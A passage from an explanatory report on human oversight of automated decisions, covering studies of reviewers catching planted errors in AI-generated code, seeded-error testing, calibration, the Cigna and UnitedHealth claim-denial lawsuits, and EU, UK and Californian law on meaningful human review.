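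The researchers measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight was how confident participants were in the final code and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight was what they did, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight was whether they fixed the silent defect.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left it in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. The detection rate ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refunds, but average confidence was above 4 for both.

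Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work on different defects. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants who generally rated themselves higher didn't spend more time or run more tests than the others, so an office can't rank its caseworkers by asking how carefully they check.

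Signs of attention such as eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful reviews from failures either. Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, versus 5.8 for those who missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, which software that measured diligence by counting keystrokes would have missed.

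### Where the checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got. Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so most failures weren't due to inactivity.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not in a way that exposed the defect | 5 |
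| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code directly | 2 |

More than half of the 43 failures came from general checks that had little chance of exposing the defect. Telling these participants to check more might only have led them to rerun the same example. The five who had evidence of the defect on their screens didn't see what it meant, so they needed a different kind of help.

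After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often (in 91% of cases, compared with 92% in the first round), but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Their average confidence hardly changed. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Because every participant saw the results, the study can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice.

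A visible failure may also have made participants more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence about how quickly the effect fades.

### Whether experience can replace a test

Participants who rated themselves as better programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Participants with more experience delegating work to AI agents were not measurably better at checking it.

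Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no such advantage for experienced programmers. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model, some of which were wrong. Assertions are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. Participants accepted 74% of the right assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

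If a rejection counts as an override, these programmers had a hit rate of 49% and a false override rate of 26%. Their sensitivity, d′, was therefore about 0.6, far below the 1.9 of the reviewer in the earlier worked example. Participants who saw a comment that left out part of what the assertion required were more confident than those who saw no comment, but no more accurate.

The two studies had conflicting results about experience, perhaps because they tested different skills. Kaufman's participants judged short assertions in an online survey, while Dissanayake's could run the code and invent tests, and experienced programmers may be better at that. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since Dissanayake's top and bottom groups had only seven and six people. Either way, a manager who chose reviewers by seniority would still need to test them, because even the advanced programmers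 missed 43% of the silent defects.

### How to plant errors in real work

An office can test its caseworkers with seeded errors, as researchers did with the physicians in Qazi's trial. The score depends largely on which errors are chosen. Dissanayake and colleagues would have reported a detection rate of 75% if they had used only the refund defect, and 8% if they had used only the hardest one. The office should therefore copy mistakes its own system has made, found in successful appeals and corrected files. The test might include a second job that belongs to someone with the same name, a disability allowance counted as income, and an award made without considering a doctor's letter. A test made up only of misspelt street names would not show whether caseworkers can catch these mistakes.

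The office then has to decide how often to plant an error. If it alters one file in a hundred, a caseworker who handles 600 files a month will meet six seeded errors a month, and the office will need more than three months to collect 20 results. Altering half the files would produce 20 results in two days, but people look harder when errors are common, so the test would not show how well the caseworker performs in an ordinary month.

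No seeded error should reach a claimant. The safest test file is a copy of a closed case under an invented name. If the office alters a live file instead, the software has to hold back every letter and payment until it has restored the original, whatever the caseworker decides. The caseworker then has to review the restored file, because he has judged only the altered one. Someone other than the caseworker should keep a list of the seeded files so that the office can exclude them from its statistics and any data it uses to train the system.

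In the test, a reviewer can catch an error, miss one, reject a right output or accept one. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out these four outcomes for airport security. To score all four, the office also needs files that it knows to be right, because when a reviewer overrides the output on an ordinary file, nobody yet knows whether he was mistaken. He should also state his grounds, because if he rejects the namesake's file on the grounds that the address looks odd, he hasn't found the error.

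Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, ran a live test of this kind with 55 programming students. Their software suggested code one line at a time, and students could press tab to accept a line. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that counted down when the program had to count up. The students didn't know this in advance, and the university's ethics board had approved the deception.

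Whether students avoided the wrong lines correlated only weakly (0.17) with how well their finished programs worked. This was partly because of the task, in which most programs either passed all the tests or failed badly. The scoring may also have contributed, because a student who accepted a wrong line and fixed it a few minutes later still failed that check. An office would have the same problem if it counted a caseworker's signature on a wrong decision as a miss, although the caseworker routinely reopens doubtful files before the letters go out.

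### How much a score can prove

Suppose a caseworker catches 14 of 20 seeded errors. His observed hit rate is 70%, but with another 20 errors of the same kind he might catch 11 or 17. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval adds two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses, which makes it more reliable for small samples:

p = (14 + 2) / (20 + 4) ≈ 0.67

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 24) ≈ 48% to 86%

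The caseworker may therefore be missing anywhere from one in seven errors to half of them. If a colleague catches 10 of 20, the office can't conclude that she is worse, because the difference could easily be chance. If the caseworker caught 140 of 200, the interval would shrink to about 63% to 76%, but at six seeded errors a month, reaching 200 would take almost three years. An office can get a useful figure for a whole team much sooner than for one person.

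It is even harder to show that a reviewer rarely overrides correct outputs. Suppose he reviews 60 outputs known to be correct and overrides none. A reviewer with a false override rate of 5% would still do this about one time in twenty, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. With a machine that errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer in the earlier example needed a false override rate below about 1% to avoid doing more harm than good. To rule out a higher rate with the same confidence, the office would need him to review about 300 correct outputs without overriding any.

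These calculations account only for chance. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors, and making it larger won't correct that.

### Why the override rate isn't enough

Planting errors takes work, so an office may prefer to count how often its caseworkers override the system, a figure it already has. With e as the machine's error rate, h as the hit rate and f as the false override rate, the override rate is:

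r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Many combinations of h and f give the same r. Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no decisions. One caseworker overrides 60% of its errors and 5% of its right decisions, which comes to 105 overrides in 1,000 files. Another overrides 105 files at random, so both have an override rate of 10.5%. The first caseworker's overrides produce a net gain of 15 correct decisions, while the second's produce a net loss of about 84.

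An override rate of zero is just as ambiguous. A caseworker who signs everything unread will have one, but so will a careful caseworker in a month when the system makes no mistakes. If the manager responds by setting a minimum rate, staff can meet it by overriding decisions at random.

The students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing tab also accepted more of the wrong ones, with a strong correlation of 0.73. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a student who accepts more suggestions will accept more wrong ones even if she is as good as anyone at spotting them. To measure that ability, researchers would have to compare how often each student accepted correct suggestions with how often she accepted wrong ones.

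### Airport screeners

Many airports continually test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's luggage and records whether the screener reports it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise seldom see one or learn whether they could spot it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the inserted images also make screeners readier to report threats, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

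The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from an airport where staff caught 88% of them. About 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags.

Unrealistic threats are probably easier to notice, so the 88% likely overstates how well screeners would find real ones. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic threat in this sample, they must have caught about 82% of the rest. However, a real bomb may not look like any of the stored images.

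Screeners who do well on the inserted images also tend to do well on a separate certification test, which supports using the scores to compare screeners. The correlation can't show that either test predicts how well they would detect real bombs, because too few turn up at airports to check.

### Mammogram readers

Breast screening allows a better comparison, because hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer. But in high-income countries, only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, according to *Look how far we have come*, so it can take several years of ordinary work to judge a reader. Screening programmes therefore also use test sets of past mammograms with confirmed diagnoses. All breast-screening readers in the UK have to take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that offers 60 cases twice a year, as Chen, James and colleagues (2023) describe in *Can a specificity-focused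 PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*.

They write that PERFORMS accurately reflects how people read mammograms in real life. *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) likewise mentions a regional study that found a strong correlation between PERFORMS scores and real-life cancer detection. The national evidence is weaker. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the test scores of 447 readers with three years of their real results. It sorted the readers into four groups by whether their real cancer detection and recall rates were high or low.

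Readers who found many cancers at work had significantly higher test scores than those who found few and recalled many healthy women. But judging from the published statistic, the four performance groups account for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. The true link is probably stronger, because dividing readers into four groups discards a lot of information. Still, on this evidence, a test score is a poor guide to how an individual reader performs at work.

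Some test results may reflect a reader's threshold for flagging a scan rather than the reader's skill. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers for two years before and two years after their first test set. Readers who caught more of the cancers in the test tended to improve more in their screening work afterwards (a correlation of 0.69), but so did readers who raised more false alarms in the test. A score that measures how well readers separate cancers from healthy tissue, whatever their threshold, was almost unrelated to improvement (0.07).

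The readers who improved may therefore have been those more willing to call an image suspicious. They also started with a lower detection rate than the others, so some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after a poor spell. Qenam and colleagues' analysis had no comparison group, so it can't show that taking the test caused the change.

The PERFORMS organisers have had to pay more attention to false alarms. Their sets normally contain many difficult cancers, but in October 2021 they added an optional set about features that don't need further investigation, because readers were recalling a growing number of healthy women.

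### Applying the same test to the machine

A machine can take the same test as its reviewers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI system on 600 PERFORMS cases that British readers had assessed between 2012 and 2023. The medical-AI company Lunit paid for the research but, according to the article, had no involvement in producing it. Because the AI and the readers assessed the same cases, neither could look better just by having easier mammograms. However, cancers are far more common in these sets than in ordinary screening, so a hospital can't use the results to predict how many false alarms the system would raise in practice.

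If the machine also states how confident it is, the office can test that too. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. Suppose the office runs a language model on 1,000 closed claims whose right answers it has established independently, with these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Share right | Errors expected from the stated confidence | Actual errors |
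|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 88% | 30 | 72 |
| 75% | 300 | 74% | 75 | 78 |
| 55% | 100 | 60% | 45 | 40 |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of claims. Here it is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 5, or about 5 percentage points. This small average obscures the most important mistake, which is overconfidence in the claims rated at 95%. If the office skipped review of those claims, it would let through 72 errors when it expected 30.

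Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a caseworker decide which files to open. To be useful for that, the scores have to be lower when the model is wrong. The office can fix poor calibration by relabelling the scores, so that "95%" becomes "88%", but this doesn't make them any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

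Xu and colleagues found this limit in GPT-5-mini, which was often as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, even after they adjusted its scores. The programmers in both studies above were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Local records and updates

A developer's published accuracy is a credential, like a caseworker's certificate. It comes from other cases, which may have fewer shared surnames or better payroll records. An office can test the system locally by running it on the office's own closed claims. If the system gets 150 randomly chosen claims right, the office can be about 95% confident that the error rate on such claims is below 2%. But if only five of those claims involve a common surname, the office still knows very little about how the system handles namesakes.

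In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that an office should keep a record of how well the reviewer and the machine perform together. If a pair has often done better than either would alone, that is evidence that their way of working is reliable for that task. The office can calculate this only once it knows the right answers, so a caseworker can't use the record to tell whether to trust the output in front of him. Ferrario and colleagues add that researchers know little about how reliable such a record remains when the AI changes or the people learn.

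An update can make the record misleading even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 20 of the office's 1,000 test claims wrong, making both 98% accurate, but the old version mostly confused people with the same name, while the new one mostly misses disability allowances. The caseworkers have learned to compare dates of birth, so their hit rate could fall sharply even though they are as careful as before.

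The office should therefore rerun its test claims after every update and compare the two versions claim by claim. It also needs some new claims each time, because a developer that has seen the old ones can train the system to get them right. If the pattern of errors has changed, the office has to change the seeded errors to match, and the caseworkers' earlier scores no longer show whether they can catch the system's mistakes. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may update it without telling the office. Running a small fixed set of claims every week would give the office a chance of noticing.

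## Time, authority and the legal right to disagree

A caseworker can catch every error his office plants to test him and still sign the namesake's refusal, even if he has noticed the wrong date of birth and understood what it means. Whether he then overrides the system depends on how much time he has, whether his manager allows it, and what happens to him if he is wrong.

### Why a reviewer signs what he doubts

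A caseworker with a quota of 30 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 15 minutes for each. If an override takes 40 minutes of paperwork, overturning one refusal uses up the time for nearly three other files. He can make up that time only by checking the day's other files less carefully, so protecting one claimant risks missing errors that harm others.

Blame may discourage him more than lost time. Suppose the office examines every override but no signatures, so a wrongly signed refusal comes to light only if the claimant appeals. Let q be his own estimate of the chance that the refusal is wrong, s the share of wrongly signed refusals that the office later discovers, and v the share of mistaken overrides that it discovers. If the office blames him equally for either mistake, overriding is the safer choice for him only when:

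q·s > (1 − q)·v

If 5% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and the office discovers every mistaken override, an official reviewing a machine's refusal has to be more than 95% sure it is wrong before overriding it is less likely to get him blamed than signing it. If he is 80% sure, he is still five times as likely to be blamed if he overrides it as if he signs it.

A duty to justify only overrides makes this worse, because overriding then takes more work and leaves a written record that critics can attack. An office could instead ask for a one-sentence reason on every file and examine signatures and overrides equally often. With s and v then equal, he would be safer overriding whenever he thought the refusal more likely wrong than right.

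The EDPS gives examples of both kinds of pressure. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher up. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generate debt notices. Staff could in theory override a notice, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

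Staff may put their employer first even without targets or threats. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A caseworker who has come to share his office's wish to cut spending might feel no conflict when he signs.

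### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

According to internal documents reported by ProPublica, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 payment requests they refused over two months in 2022. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked each billed test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. Bills that didn't match went to medical directors, the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

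One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. Spending two minutes on each file would have taken more than 4,000 hours, enough to occupy about a dozen doctors full time over that period. Every month, the directors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

The speed of these refusals also made them profitable. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional refusal, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small bills was cheaper. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would lead it to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a conventional review would have cost.

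Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm, and that it checks bills only after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. In a fuller statement, Cigna says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that medical directors have no incentive to refuse the rest. It adds that the savings go to clients such as employers, and that a physician can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code.

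This defence is partly fair. Matching codes doesn't take medical judgement, and if both the list and the code on the bill are right, a longer look at the file would change little. But the 94% are claims that nobody refused, and the dispute is about the others. Cigna says its medical directors review those, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse does.

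The list can also be wrong about a particular patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and, seven months after the test, found it justified, and Cigna paid. The company expected only about 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

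Patients have sued Cigna over the process. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the software. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the judge doubted that a doctor could even oversee the algorithm in 1.2 seconds.

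At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna did. Three of the six patients couldn't challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that their claims had never gone through it. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter, and there were no such letters for these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this, and Cigna held the records that might have contained some.

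In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and noted that the court had dismissed every patient's claim for unpaid benefits. The remaining dispute is therefore about how Cigna decided, and a patient could win it without showing that Cigna should have paid the bill. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

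### UnitedHealth's one per cent target

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, is about nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool. According to the article, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

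For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could still allow one patient an extra day, but only by taking a day from another or missing the target. Even staff who had read the whole file, had plenty of time and knew the prediction was wrong would have had a reason to follow it.

UnitedHealth rejects the idea that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, calling it a "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later but required the company to hand over documents that could help answer it. These cover how nH Predict works, whether its developers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and what the company's internal AI Review Board discussed. UnitedHealth also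 has to produce documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care patients get. The court refused the patients' request for the source code and the data behind the tool. The disciplinary records are likely to be more useful than the code for determining whether staff were free to disagree.

The same order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding doesn't show how much of the increase came from the tool rather than from naviHealth's management, or how many of the added refusals were wrong.

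As in the Cigna case, the patients rely partly on what the insurer promised. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the surviving claims allege that it broke its contracts by using AI instead. An insurer that had promised nothing about who decides would have been harder to sue for breach of contract.

The case hasn't reached trial. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 14 September to file expert evidence for a class action. In August, the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence more than a year after the deadline. The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in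 effect alter prices filed with a regulator.

### What successful appeals reveal

The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the patients' complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the refusals were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980 refusals. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the share of wrongful refusals could be anything from 0.18% to almost 100%.

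People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% may well be too high. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the patient sends new evidence, in which case the first decision could have been reasonable given the evidence then on file. But a low number of appeals doesn't show that mistakes are rare, since patients may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can.

Other figures give a more useful minimum for the error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans, which insure mostly older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these and won more than 80% of the appeals, so the plans reversed at least 9.6% of all their refusals. A congressional committee's figures, reported by ProPublica, imply that Cigna's own Medicare plans reversed about 16%. By contrast, Rogin cites federal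 data showing that customers appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million refusals insurers made in 2021.

The reversal rate is also weak evidence about nH Predict in particular, because it was almost as high for refusals overall. Federal investigators found that plans reversed about 95% of all appealed refusals for stays in skilled-nursing facilities, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed.

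### What the EU AI Act asks of a reviewer

Both American cases rely on contracts and general insurance law, while the EU has written rules for the reviewer's job. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so it would normally cover the welfare office's system. It would not cover a program that only follows rules written by people, because the Act doesn't count such a program as AI.

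Article 14 is mainly about the design of the system. Under its first paragraph, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The second sets the aim of reducing risks, including those from misuse that the developer could have foreseen. The third requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which the developer either builds in or specifies for the organisation that uses the system. The fourth lists what the reviewer must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

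- **Understand the system's abilities and limits**, and monitor it for anomalies. The caseworker would need to know that it sometimes confuses people who share a name.
- **Stay aware of automation bias**. Awareness is a modest demand, given that trained physicians still accepted a language model's planted errors.
- **Interpret the output correctly**, so that he doesn't read "match found" as "identity confirmed".
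- **Decide not to use the system**, or disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.
- **Intervene or stop it** with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues have a counterpart on this list. Understanding and interpretation give the overseer epistemic access, overriding and stopping give causal power, and awareness of automation bias may help with self-control. Nothing on the list corresponds to fitting intentions, so a system could satisfy every item even if the office paid its caseworkers by the number of refusals they signed.

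Article 26 comes closer to that problem, because it applies to the organisation that uses the system. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A manager who forbids overrides would plainly violate this, since the caseworker would have no authority. It is less clear whether a quota of 90 files a day violates it. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no minimum amount of time and doesn't mention targets, pay or protection from reprisals.

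Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each would wrongly confirm a false match 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will do so only 4% of the time. If the second person sees the first one's answer and copies it, the rate stays at 20%. The EDPS also distinguishes between two people judging in parallel and one checking the other's decision. Even people judging in parallel may make the same mistake, for example if both look at the same blurred photograph. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, all areas where a false match could do a great deal of harm.

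These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. As The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

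### When a signature doesn't count

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

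A caseworker's signature alone doesn't take an office's refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have left her without an explanation, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score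 it hadn't calculated.

The Court didn't define how strongly a decision must draw on a score to meet its test. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, but a high rate of agreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. It treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement. Answering that requires evidence of what the officers did in the cases where they agreed with the system.

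In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had shut some drivers out of its app for alleged fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the decisions. The court wasn't convinced that this review was much more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the employees hadn't spoken to the drivers first. The ruling in effect makes the company prove that the review was real, which is sensible because drivers can't observe it. In the Ola case, the court also treated using fraud probability scores and earnings profiles to allocate work as automated decision-making that the company had to explain.

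The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the country's version of Article 22 with a more permissive one. Organisations may automate significant decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, but anyone judging it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A minister can specify cases that do or don't qualify, so a future government could use regulations to classify quite minimal review as meaningful.

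California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete test of human involvement, in regulations that businesses using automated tools for significant decisions must follow from January 2027. A person must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file would fail the second requirement, whatever his qualifications. The rules apply only to businesses, so they wouldn't help a claimant against a public welfare office.

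None of these laws sets a minimum time per case. That is probably right, since reading a medical history takes much longer than comparing two dates of birth. But without a minimum, a reviewer who complains about a quota has to argue from general words such as "support" or "meaningful".

### What the affected person can demand

| Law | Reasons | Human review | Changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No individual right to it | No |
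| GDPR | Meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision | Yes, for a solely automated decision | A right to contest the decision, but not to win |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information about a solely automated decision | Yes, for a solely automated decision | A right to contest the decision, but not to win |
| California's regulations | The tool's logic and how the business used its output | An appeal to a human, if the business offers this instead of an opt-out | Only if the human reviewer overturns the decision |

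In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what reasons the GDPR requires for an automated decision, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result. A company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

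Such an explanation, for example "Without the second job, the system would have approved your claim", could show the benefit claimant exactly what to dispute. But it can also present a false record as a fact about her, and she then has to realise that she needs to get the record corrected, not change her working hours. The GDPR gives her a separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether or not a human made the decision. Correcting the record wouldn't reverse the refusal by itself, but it would remove the ground for it.

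Oddly, her right to human review depends on how the caseworker failed. If he signed without looking, the refusal was solely automated, and the office owes her the safeguards for such decisions. The Court said in the SCHUFA case that these must include human intervention even when the decision relies on a law rather than a contract. If he looked carefully and still made a mistake, Article 22 doesn't apply, and she has to use the ordinary appeal against a benefit decision, where a tribunal may be able to replace the refusal with an award.

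A right to contest a decision is most useful when somebody outside the office that made it can change the result. Van Terheyden could appeal both internally and externally, and the internal appeal only produced another refusal. A second caseworker with the same quota, screen and manager as the first has good reason to agree with the original decision.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

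The legal scholar and policy researcher Ben Green argues that rules like these can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect, since they defer to wrong outputs and override right ones. Green argues that the policies therefore offer false reassurance, because an agency can adopt an unreliable or unjust system, point to the human who signs its decisions, and avoid the question of whether it should be using the system at all.

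Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

Oversight can also shift blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little training. They failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board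 died. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the people who decided how the automation would hand over control and how the pilots would practise for it.

Operators can still be at fault under Elish's account. The EDPS describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show instead of doing her job. Investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against driver distraction, a fault that blaming only her would have left in place.

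In its 2025 report, the EDPS accepts much of this criticism but argues that oversight can work if organisations give reviewers enough time, train them on examples of the system's failures, and make sure that nobody suffers for overriding it. It says outside auditors should check whether reviewers defer to the system too much. After an accident, organisations should investigate the whole system, including alerts and procedures, before anyone blames the operator. The EDPS also recommends collecting complaints from affected people, which may reveal patterns that a single reviewer can't see.

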